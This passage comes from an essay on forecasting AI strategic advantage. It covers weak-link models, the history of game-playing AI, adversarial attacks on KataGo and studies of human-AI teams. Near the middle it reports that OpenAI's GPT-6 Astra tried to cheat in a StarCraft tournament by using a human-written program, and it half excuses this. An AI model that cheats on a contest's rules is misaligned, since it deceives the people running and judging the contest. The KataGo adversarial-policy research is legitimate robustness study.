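One way is to replace a weak skill with a strong one, as chess programs did when they used search instead of strategic understanding. Jones and Tonetti's own model allows this. Tasks can't replace each other, but within a task a machine can replace a person completely, and a new procedure can replace an old one. This suggests improving the product rule by choosing the best available method for each step before multiplying the probabilities. If the AI has a 50% chance of reading a chart correctly but a 97% chance of getting the same numbers from the underlying data, the step counts as 0.97.

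Another way is to redesign the process to remove the step, as Google did when it stopped building slides in code. At first nobody could edit the resulting pictures, but most people prefer good slides to dull ones, even if they can't edit the good ones.

A third option is to hire a human. A person who does the weak step correctly 95% of the time brings the ten-step project's chance of success to 0.87, but the project then moves at that person's pace. Hiring is also less useful in a contest than in ordinary business, because a secret project may not be able to advertise and a rival can hire the same people.

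Critics think the weak-link forecasts leave out much of this ingenuity. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti spread innovation over all tasks, when people would aim it at the bottlenecks. The product rule supports Coey, since the reward for fixing the last weak step grows as everything else improves. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects to assuming a fixed list of necessary tasks with a long tail of slow ones, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios.

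The critics are right about the direction, but it is hard to know how far to go. Some steps have been hard to automate despite a great deal of money and effort. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years to develop since the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

We should also be careful about assuming that AI will stay weak at the same steps. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics and answering questions, which are now among the main things people use AI for. Erdil concludes that for tasks AI can't yet do at all, it is better to ask how hard they are in principle than to extend current trends. But a forecaster in 2016 could equally have missed the weaknesses that matter now.

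Finally, some contests don't need a chain at all. If there are several independent ways to win and any one of them is enough, the chance of success is

Q = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

A system with a 90% chance on one route and 1% on each of nine others has a 91% chance overall, though its average is only about 10%. Nearly all of the overall chance comes from the peak. Jones makes the related point that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because an attacker needs to break only one link in somebody else's chain. Ordinary markets can also reward peaks. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines weak links in production with a "superstar" effect among finished goods, where the most productive industries count disproportionately because consumers can easily switch between goods.

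A lot depends on who chooses the contest. An AI company that can choose needs a system that excels at only a few skills, but rivals who can choose will pick whatever that system is worst at. General strategic advantage requires winning many contests that rivals choose, so it should arrive later than the first impressive victories suggest.

### Choosing a rule

The practical method is to start from the project rather than the formula:

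1. List the steps, including those that people do without thinking of them as work.
2. For each weak step, ask whether the system can skip it, replace it with something it does well, retry it, or pay someone else to do it.
3. Choose a rule for the weak steps that survive.

Consider whether an AI company could earn $5 billion a year from medicines by 2030. It can hire people to deal with regulators and pay an established firm to sell to hospitals. It can cheaply repeat the search for promising molecules on a computer, but the real test is a clinical trial, which is slow, expensive and unavoidable. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including six for trials and official review. Even if AI cut everything else to nothing, development would be only 1.7 times faster, and a drug begun in 2027 would arrive in 2033.

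The forecast for new medicines should therefore be very low, however good the models become at chemistry. But the company in that question can choose its industries, so it could avoid this problem by selling insurance instead.

The rule also determines whether to expect gradual or sudden change:

| The steps that remain | Rule | What steady progress in the skills produces |
|---|---|---|
| Strength in one makes up for weakness in another | Average | Gradual improvement |
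| All must succeed, and nobody can catch mistakes in time | Product | Little for a long time, then rapid improvement |
| One step limits everything else | Weakest link | Nothing until that step improves, then a rise to the level of the next weakest |
| People do part of the work at their own pace | Amdahl's law | Modest gains until the human part has almost gone, then a leap |
| Any one success is enough | Several routes | A jump when the first strong peak appears |

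Under the product rule, a project's chance of success can rise fairly suddenly even without a single bottleneck. If a system improves evenly on all ten steps, its chance of finishing the project is 11% when its probability of success on each step is 0.8, 35% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.99. Under the weakest-link rule, the project improves only as suddenly as the weakest skill, so if that skill improves slowly, the change will surprise only people who weren't tracking it.

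The most likely mistake is to leave steps off the list. Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that the number of radiologists keeps growing, even though nobody seems to have identified a task at which they beat AI. Narayanan suspects that most people couldn't divide their own job into tasks so completely that automating each one would automate the job. This only seems possible with other people's jobs because we don't know them as well.

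A forecaster can test for this by having the system attempt some whole projects and comparing its success rate with the one the rule predicts. Suppose the success rates on the separate steps multiply to 46%. If the system finishes 70% of the projects, it is probably recovering from some of its mistakes, or its failures tend to fall on the same few projects. If it finishes 20%, the list of steps is probably missing something, and the forecaster should find out what before predicting any dates.

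## Use the record of game-playing programs

Most records of AI progress cover only a few years, but the record for chess covers almost seventy, from programs that played like beginners to programs that no human can beat. Several other games have shorter records. A forecaster can use these records to estimate how long machines take to pass people at a skill, and to see how much of an advantage they gain by doing so.

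### When machines passed people

The table covers five games. StarCraft is a video game in which players build and command armies in real time. Diplomacy is a board game about conquering Europe, in which seven players negotiate in private and may break their promises. Poker means two-player Texas hold'em with no limit on bets, though the first date is for a version with fixed bets. In the last column, "help with training" means human games to learn from, and "help during play" means a human partner.

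| Game | Amateur level | First win over a champion | Reliably above all humans | Human help no longer useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1996 (one game), 1997 (a match) | About 2006 | Training: 2017. Play: disputed |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2016 | 2017, with a serious exception | Training: 2017 |
| Poker | Late 1990s | 2017 (four leading professionals) | 2017 | Training: 2017 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | None, but a strong professional lost in 2018 | Not shown | Not shown |
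| Diplomacy | 2022 | None | Not shown | Not shown |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800, roughly a beginner's. The research group couldn't trace the origin of that number, so it treats 1957 as the latest possible date. Internet Chess Club's *A Chronology of Computer Chess* (2025) lists later milestones. A program won a game against a master, David Levy, in 1978, and another beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988. At the end of that year Garry Kasparov, the world champion, said that a computer "will never beat Karpov or me". Just over seven years later IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, and in May 1997 it beat him in a six-game match by 3½ to 2½.

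Many people remember 1997 as the year computers overtook humans at chess, but a player can win a match without being the stronger player. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Consider a program rated 100 points below the champion. Its expected score is 0.36, which could mean that it wins 20% of its games, draws 32% and loses the rest. It would still win a six-game match about one time in eight. Deep Blue had also lost an earlier match in 1996. Over the two matches together Kasparov scored 6½ points to its 5½, though IBM had improved the machine in between.

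AI Impacts therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings. Kasparov's 2851 was then the highest rating any human had achieved. By the formula, a lead of 51 points gives an expected score of 57%. The date is somewhat uncertain, because the Swedish list is separate from the one that rates people, and it covers programs on ordinary computers. Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine that IBM retired after the match, so part of the nine-year delay may be the time home computers took to catch up with a supercomputer. That doesn't explain all of the delay, since Vladimir Kramnik, another world champion, could still draw a match with a leading program in 2002.

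Progress in Go was faster at the end. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and thinks programs were better than beginners by 1987. In March 2016, AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one (Wikipedia, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*). In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Grace doesn't treat that win as proof that AlphaGo was better than the best human either, and argues from a later version instead. The October 2017 version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, so if the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should win more than half of its games against him.

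This argument assumes that if A usually beats B, and B is competitive with C, then A will do well against C. That is normally true in Go, with a strange exception described below.

People can no longer compete with the best Go programs on even terms. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported in September 2026 that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo, but he started with a two-stone handicap and had a time advantage, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). A forecaster should check for such advantages before treating a result like this as evidence that humans have caught up.

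Luck matters so much in poker that a short match would show almost nothing about who plays better. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals in January 2017 and won convincingly.

The dates for StarCraft are weaker. Korzekwa (2020) measures from 1998, when it was probably already possible to write a program that could beat someone new to the game, to 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa, who seems to have ranked about 13th that season. Korzekwa points out that this win doesn't show AlphaStar was the better player in general, and that the comparison looks worse for the AI if it can't issue commands faster than a human hand. The two dates also belong to different games, because AlphaStar played the sequel. By late 2019 a version with tighter limits on speed ranked above 99.8% of active players,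 but the best players could still beat it.

Diplomacy has the least impressive result in the table but perhaps the most relevant, since players win by persuading others. Meta's Cicero has never played a championship match, but in 2022 it played 40 online games against people. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

### What combined inside each game

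A chess program needs to look ahead and evaluate the positions it reaches. Early programs evaluated positions crudely, mostly by counting pieces and adding points for things like a safe king. Human masters were far better at this. But much of positional judgement is sensing what will happen ten moves later, and a machine that can calculate ten moves ahead doesn't need that sense. Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, is a clear historical case of one skill substituting for another.

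The same substitution failed in Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves, and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Programmers also had no crude way to judge a Go position, because all the stones are worth the same.

AlphaGo solved this by learning to judge. As Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, explains, it first studied games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands against itself. (Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind.) It used this learned judgement to decide where to look. At each point in its search, a program of this type explores the move with the highest value of

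Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the program's initial estimate of how promising the move is, Q is the average result of the lines it has already explored after that move, N is how many times it has searched the position, n is how many times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. At first n is small, so P has a lot of influence. As n grows, the second term shrinks, and the search results in Q count for more than the initial estimate. An expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016) called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search.

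We can see how much the combination adds by looking at KataGo, which works in much the same way and is free for anyone to test. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the 2022 version, with no search, played about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players. When it examined 4,096 positions per move, it was much stronger than any human. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 positions per move for a later version. So a skill that is very good by human standards can become superhuman when combined with a modest amount of a complementary skill. This supports people who expect sudden jumps.

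AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. In these systems, move prediction and search also improve each other, because the program learns to predict which moves its search will choose, and better predictions improve the next search. In its first 100 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest while searching about a thousandth as many positions (scores from The New Atlantis). That result corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points.

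DeepMind used one method, AlphaZero, to train a separate network for each of three games, and the chess network had not learned to play Go. A method that works in many fields is good evidence that progress will spread to new ones, but not that any single system can already compete in them.

The other programs combined different components. Libratus computed a general strategy before the match, recalculated the later part of each hand during play, and each night repaired the gaps its opponents had been probing. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, then played in a league that included opponents trained only to find its weaknesses.

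Cicero is the closest of these to a general strategist. A planner used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each of the other players would do, and then chose Cicero's moves. A language model wrote messages to fit the plan, such as an offer to support a neighbour's attack, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical or would have harmed the plan. The planner then used the other players' replies in its next predictions. Cicero needed both parts because the planner couldn't negotiate by itself and language models of that period were very poor at strategy.

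In all these cases, people decided how to connect the parts, and they could do so because the parts exchanged something simple, such as a list of promising moves or an intended attack. It's harder to say what a system that is good at chemistry should pass to one that is good at lobbying. Modern AI agents can partly connect systems themselves, by writing code and calling other programs, so the record of games may overstate how much time and work it will take to combine skills.

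### What did not follow

By 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, more than 650 points above Rybka's in 2006. Its expected score against the best human player in history would be about 98%. Yet the added skill gave its owners almost no advantage outside chess.

This is because the programmers had already done the work that is hard elsewhere. They gave the machine a complete list of legal moves, an exact definition of winning and a result at the end of every game. It could practise millions of times for almost nothing, on a board that behaved exactly like the real one. A company trying to beat a competitor has none of this. It may not know which moves are possible, its managers may disagree about what counts as winning, and a rival can change the rules by going to court.

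Vazquez Nunez notes that computers have not meaningfully automated jobs in chess despite their superhuman play, and that human chess has flourished online while few people watch the computer championship. Spectators wanted to see people play. That preference wouldn't matter in a war, so the example of chess jobs offers no reassurance about strategic contests.

AlphaGo did lead to later advances, but indirectly. Hassabis describes AlphaProof, which reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, as its most direct descendant, and says that recent Gemini models use some of the same techniques. He has an obvious interest in telling the story this way, but the link is plausible. Getting from AlphaGo to AlphaProof took eight years and a lot of new engineering, and the result was another specialised system, which still needed days of computing and experts to translate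 the problems. Hassabis grants that DeepMind's scientific models are "highly specialized" and that the largest breakthroughs will need general ones.

General models haven't matched the best specialized game programs either. According to the Internet Chess Club's chronology, language models still couldn't match engines like Stockfish in 2025. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered a StarCraft tournament for programs and had trouble beating its rivals, according to GRYOnline.pl's *GPT-6 Astra miała dość porażek w StarCraft*. Instead of improving its own code, it tried to use a human-written program (Lane 2026, *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*).

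This was cheating, but outside a tournament it might have been a sensible way to do the job. A general model that can run Stockfish can produce superhuman chess moves, whether or not it plays well on its own. Hassabis expects future systems to call on specialised tools in this way. If so, a general system could gain the skill of each narrow program that people have built, provided it recognises when the program applies. Game records don't measure how well AI does this, because a chess program is built only for chess and never has to identify the task.

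### The weakness in KataGo

Wang and colleagues found an exception to the rule that stronger players beat weaker ones. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level of the best humans. Yet the program was so bad at Go in general that amateurs could beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose.

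A person could exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned from the program's games and then won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, whereas Shin, the best player in the world, had received a two-stone head start against a program.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to the program's training. This worked against the original attacker, but not against one that had trained further. Tseng and colleagues then tested three kinds of defence: more training on known attacks, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving, and a new program built on a different type of neural network. All three failed against newly trained attackers.

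| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after the first defence | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after training on newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
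| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row in the table, so readers can't use it to rank the defences. But even the lowest figure is remarkable for an opponent with so little general skill. Extra search helped but didn't solve the problem, and examining 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Superhuman skill is not always brittle. KataGo had been public for about three years before anyone reported this weakness, and it remained far better than people in ordinary games. The attackers could also practise against a frozen copy as often as they liked. The original attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong Go programs it had never practised on. Defence also made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version when that version examined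 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. A program that changes between games, as Libratus did overnight, is also harder to attack than a frozen one.

A forecast of strategic advantage therefore depends partly on whether rivals can access the system. A company that publishes its best model or sells access to it lets every rival search for weaknesses in private. Rivals have much less to study when a state keeps its model secret.

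Go is also a favourable setting for the defence, as Tseng and colleagues stress. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, whereas an enemy in a real conflict can fake documents, jam sensors or bribe the operator. A forecaster who learns that an AI beats human commanders in 95% of exercises should ask how many of those commanders had months to practise against it.

### Which base rates to borrow

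The most obvious number to take from games is how long machines take to cross the human range. Chess took about 49 years from beginner to best in the world, and Go and draughts each took more than 30. By contrast, AI Impacts (2020) found that image classification took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) found that where AI has passed experts since 2023 on bounded tasks with checkable answers, it has usually gone from well below their level to at or above it in one to two years. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, the best model scored 39% in late 2023, compared with 65% for experts, and models passed the experts within about a year.

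These figures cover different gaps in skill. The gap between an ordinary graduate and an expert answering science questions is much smaller than the gap between a chess beginner and a champion. If we count from the first win over a grandmaster, chess took 18 years, from 1988 to 2006. In Go, AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Ke Jie 19 months later. Progress in chess had to wait for faster computers, while AlphaGo benefited from a new method and a rich company that wanted fast results. Today's AI has both advantages, so for a bounded task that AI can practice easily and that has clear results, the recent figure of one to two years is a better starting point than the 49 years from chess.

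The delay between a first win and dominance was ten years in chess (from the first game Deep Blue won to Rybka's rating), a little over one year in Go, and almost nothing in poker. Three cases are too few to average. But if an AI beat a leading human team tomorrow at some game-like contest, it would be reasonable to put most of the probability on dominance within two years and perhaps a fifth on a much longer wait. The wait can be long even when the machine improves steadily, as it did in chess.

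Expert opinion deserves less weight than either number, because experts on games have been wrong in both directions. AlphaGo's win came a decade earlier than many of them expected. But in 1968 the AI pioneer John McCarthy bet David Levy that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy won the bet.

A forecaster shouldn't use game-playing programs to estimate the probability that dominance at one skill leads to wider power. None of the five programs in the table gained such power, and a standard rule for small samples would turn that into a one in seven chance for the next. That figure would be meaningless, because winning at Go can't get a program money or weapons, however well it plays. A system that is superhuman at hacking or AI research might be able to get both, so the record of games is very weak evidence about those skills.

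### Were the games chosen because machines could win?

This record is somewhat biased, because researchers picked games partly because they suited machines. But they also chose chess and Go for being hard, and then needed decades to win. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who wrote a landmark paper on computer chess in 1950, thought chess ideal for programming partly because its rules are so clearly defined, but he also liked it because people find it hard to play well. In 2004, the computer scientist Peter Drake described Go as one of the "grand problems" of AI, which seemed easy to solve but wasn't (IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) repeats the remark).

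The games are a biased sample of contests in general, but a fairly good sample of hard contests with clear rules, such as proving theorems in Lean. Running an election campaign isn't that kind of contest, so a forecaster should barely use the game record for it.

People also tend to list games after machines have won them, which biases the sample by leaving out games where progress is slow. Stratego, in which players hide the identity of their pieces, would have been easy to forget in 2020. DeepMind's program DeepNash played it in 2022, but it was 2026 before a program, Ataraxos, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, by 15 games to one with four draws, as Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reported. Forecasters can correct for this bias by keeping unfinished games in the sample. StarCraft should count as "more than 28 years so far" instead of 21, though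 the delay is partly due to neglect, since DeepMind ended its public effort to beat the top human players after 2019.

The remaining bias comes from practice. Ataraxos played 163 million games of Stratego against itself, which would take a person more than 18,000 years at an hour per game. This was possible because Stratego's rules stay the same. No system could prepare that way for the surprise tournament proposed earlier, where organisers reveal the rules of five contests only on the day. Forecasters should therefore be less confident that an AI would win that tournament than the record alone would justify, unless the AI has also shown that it can play a new game well after reading the rules once.

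## Use the record of human-AI teams

A machine can beat everyone at a task and still do it better with a person's help. Contests between people and machines can't reveal this, so testing for it requires comparing a person and an AI working together with each of them working alone. The team gain is how much the pair outperforms the better of the two. A positive gain means people still contribute something the machine lacks. If the gain falls to zero and stays there however people organise the work, people no longer contribute to that task, and a forecaster can date when that happened.

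The date when the team gain ends matters in a contest. Until then, an AI's owner needs skilled people to get the most out of it, and a rival with better people may be able to make up for a worse AI. Afterwards, the owner can run as many copies as its computers allow without hiring anyone.

Uplift, unlike team gain, is the improvement over a person who works without AI. Someone who copies a brilliant AI's answers gets a large uplift but no team gain. Many of the best-known studies measure only uplift.

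### When it pays to override the AI

Suppose an AI answers every question and a person then decides which ones to take over. On the questions the person leaves alone, the team does exactly as well as the AI. The whole difference comes from the rest:

team accuracy − AI accuracy = s × (h − a)

Here s is the share of questions the person takes over, h is the person's accuracy on them, and a is the accuracy the AI would have had on the same questions. If the person takes over 10% and gets 60% of those right where the AI would have got 40%, the team gains 2 percentage points. If the AI would have got 80% right, the team loses 2 points.

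So people don't need to be better than the AI overall, as long as they are better on the questions they take over. But this gets harder as the AI improves. Take yes-or-no questions, and suppose the AI is wrong on a share e of them. If a person changes a share c of its wrong answers and a share b of its right ones, the difference is

e × c − (1 − e) × b

which is positive only if c/b is greater than (1 − e)/e. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, the person must be more than 4 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, it is 99 times. For example, someone who changes half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones adds 6 points to the first AI's score, but would take about 2 points off an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. The same person, with the same eye for mistakes, has gone from useful to harmful because the machine got better.

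Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general version of this rule. If the AI alone does better than the person alone, and the team always keeps an answer that both partners gave, the team beats both partners exactly when most of the person's overrides are right. They also published counts from seven sets of medical diagnoses, in which doctors first gave their own opinion, then saw the AI's, then decided. The last two columns below come from applying the formula to those counts.

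| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | AI answers changed | Changes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 29% | 45% |
| Heart rhythms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 21% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 22% | 37% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 16% | 48% |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 28% | 69% |
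| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 21% | 60% |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 15% | 74% |

The team gain was negative in the first four rows, where the AI was better alone, and positive in the last three, where the doctors were better alone. This is partly automatic, because an AI that is better overall is right in most disagreements, so a doctor who can't tell which ones it gets wrong will usually be wrong to stick with their own answer.

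Campagner and colleagues call the first pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The problem in the knee study looks more like stubbornness. The radiologists kept their own wrong diagnosis 238 times when the AI was right, but gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 21 times.

Only two of the seven studies, on spinal fractures and bowel growths, used a real AI system, and both had a positive team gain. The other five used simulated AI, whose mistakes may not be the kind a doctor could learn to spot. That is a reason to give the four failures less weight.

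### Advanced, freestyle and correspondence chess

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a computer. He played the first match in 1998 in León, Spain, against grandmaster Veselin Topalov, according to the Internet Chess Club. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the aim was "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers they drew 3–3, so the machines seem to have cancelled most of Kasparov's advantage in calculation. But both players had a computer, and neither played against a computer on its own, so we can't use the match to measure how much teaming up helped.

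Freestyle tournaments came closer, because they allowed any mix of people and machines, including machines alone. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated 1398), won the first big one in 2005 with three computers. By the Elo formula, Cramton alone should score less than 1% against a grandmaster rated 2500, yet the pair beat teams of strong grandmasters who also had computers.

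A less famous result bears most directly on team gain. One machine, Dieb Fritz, reached the knockout stage without human intervention, which the Hydra chess supercomputers had failed to do. There, a grandmaster with a lesser machine completely outclassed it (ChessBase, *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*). So in at least one encounter in 2005, a person still added more than better hardware did.

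It is less clear what the amateurs added. Kasparov credited the way they directed the computers to look deeply into particular positions. That is a skill at running chess programs rather than at playing chess, and few people would have thought to list it beforehand. But three computers also provide more computing power than one, and another program could do part of the amateurs' manual work, comparing several programs' evaluations.

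Two years later, a 32-processor computer playing on its own finished first in a field of 112 in the qualifying stage of the sixth event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). People were still useful, though. By the eighth event Cramton was back among the finalists under another name, ChessBase noted, and a Danish mathematician rated 2163 reached one of the later finals with an ordinary dual-core computer.

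Popular accounts say people stopped being useful to chess engines anywhere from about 2007 to the late 2010s. These dates can differ by a decade because so few games bear on the question. If a person adds 20 rating points to an engine, the team should score 53% against the engine alone. If half the games are draws, it would take about 600 games for that lead to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. The ten finalists of 2007 used different computers and would have played only nine games each if everyone met once. None of these tournaments was a fair test, which would be a long match between an expert team and the engine it uses, on the same hardware, repeated every year or so.

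Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, should give a person the best chance to help an engine. The main international federation lets players use engines, and at the highest level nearly all games now end in draws. People may no longer add anything, or the engines may make so few losing mistakes that there is nothing left to correct, since a team can't improve on the AI by more than the AI's own error rate. Either way, when two such teams play each other, the people on neither side can win the game for their team.

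In chess, human help stayed useful for at least eight years after a machine beat the world champion. Deep Blue won in 1997, and in 2005 people, including very weak players, were still improving on the play of good machines. The maximum is unknown, but AI now improves faster at most tasks than chess programs did then, so eight years is probably too long a guess for a task that AI can easily practise.

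### A hundred experiments on teams

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) provide the broadest evidence in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They combined the 370 resulting comparisons using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

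| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something | +0.19 |

People did much better with AI than without it, but on average the person or the AI, whichever was stronger, would have done better still alone. A typical decision task was choosing from a fixed set of answers, and a typical creative task was writing a text. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 of the 370 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

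Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the split, since both used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the team 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people got 81%, the AI 73%, and the team 90%. The AI got 27 of every hundred bird pictures wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. People who know little about fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to doubt.

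These experiments give reason for caution about inferring a date from a falling team gain. In more than 95% of them, a person had the final say. When the AI was the stronger partner, that arrangement made the person a source of errors, but a different arrangement might have kept the person's useful advice. Only 3 of the experiments divided the work in advance so that each partner did what it was better at, and they found a small gain that could easily be due to chance. The collection also leaves out jobs that neither partner can do alone, where a team would look best. Teams are compared with whichever partner happened to score higher, so chance slightly raises the baseline.

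Another reason to expect better from teams is that hardly anyone in these experiments had a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the collection. The typical participant did 30 tasks in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. Among people who saw the AI's explanations, g was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations seem to make people trust the AI more, whether or not that trust is warranted, unless they can check the results.

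The +0.30 comes from 24 comparisons, and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. In three studies with more detailed data, Berger and colleagues found that people who got useful signals gradually learned to side with the AI when it was the better partner. This improves accuracy, but deferring to a better AI only raises the team gain to zero, and people have to learn where the AI is wrong to raise it further.

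Some people can still improve on what AI does alone, according to two papers from 2026. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, participants decided how much stock to order, with advice from a standard formula and a language model. The team scored 0.534, about 10% more than the 0.484 scored by the better of the person and the AI working alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* studied image classification by teams of one person and one model. The gain was 2.1% when the two partners' confidence predicted their accuracy about equally well, and 5.8% when the partners differed most in this. If a partner's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy, the team can use it to decide whose answer to accept.

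All the experiments in the main collection predate the current generation of models, so their scores are out of date. The pattern in them is more durable because it depends on whether people's overrides correct more errors than they introduce. A forecaster should expect team gain in a decision task to turn negative around the time the AI overtakes the people who check it, unless those people have had real practice at finding its errors.

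### Trials that measure uplift

In the 2023 experiment behind the phrase "jagged frontier", Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues gave 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants realistic assignments and let some of them use GPT-4. They did not test the AI alone. On 18 tasks inside the frontier, such as proposing a new shoe and planning its launch, consultants with the AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that judges rated about 40% better. Another assignment, outside the frontier, required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes to advise a company on its brands. About 84% of consultants got it right without AI, and 60% to 70% with it.

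GPT-4 is long obsolete, and a current model might well solve the brand problem, but the direction of the consultants' mistake is still interesting. Some of them abandoned a correct answer that they would have reached alone, whereas the knee radiologists stuck to their own errors. People can trust an AI too much or too little, so advice to trust it more or less is useless unless we know which mistake they are making.

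People may not know whether the AI is helping. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose which of 246 tasks the programmers could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had made them take 19% longer.

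METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who returned from the first trial, AI now cut the time tasks took by 18%, with a plausible range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the newcomers, it cut the time by 4%, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both ranges include zero, but METR (2026) explained in a February update that the estimated savings are probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

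In November METR tried a design that avoids this problem by giving everybody an AI. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program for training a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, which is 1.8 times as fast. The result shows how much a better model helps the person using it but, for the same reason as in León, doesn't show how much the person adds to the model's work.

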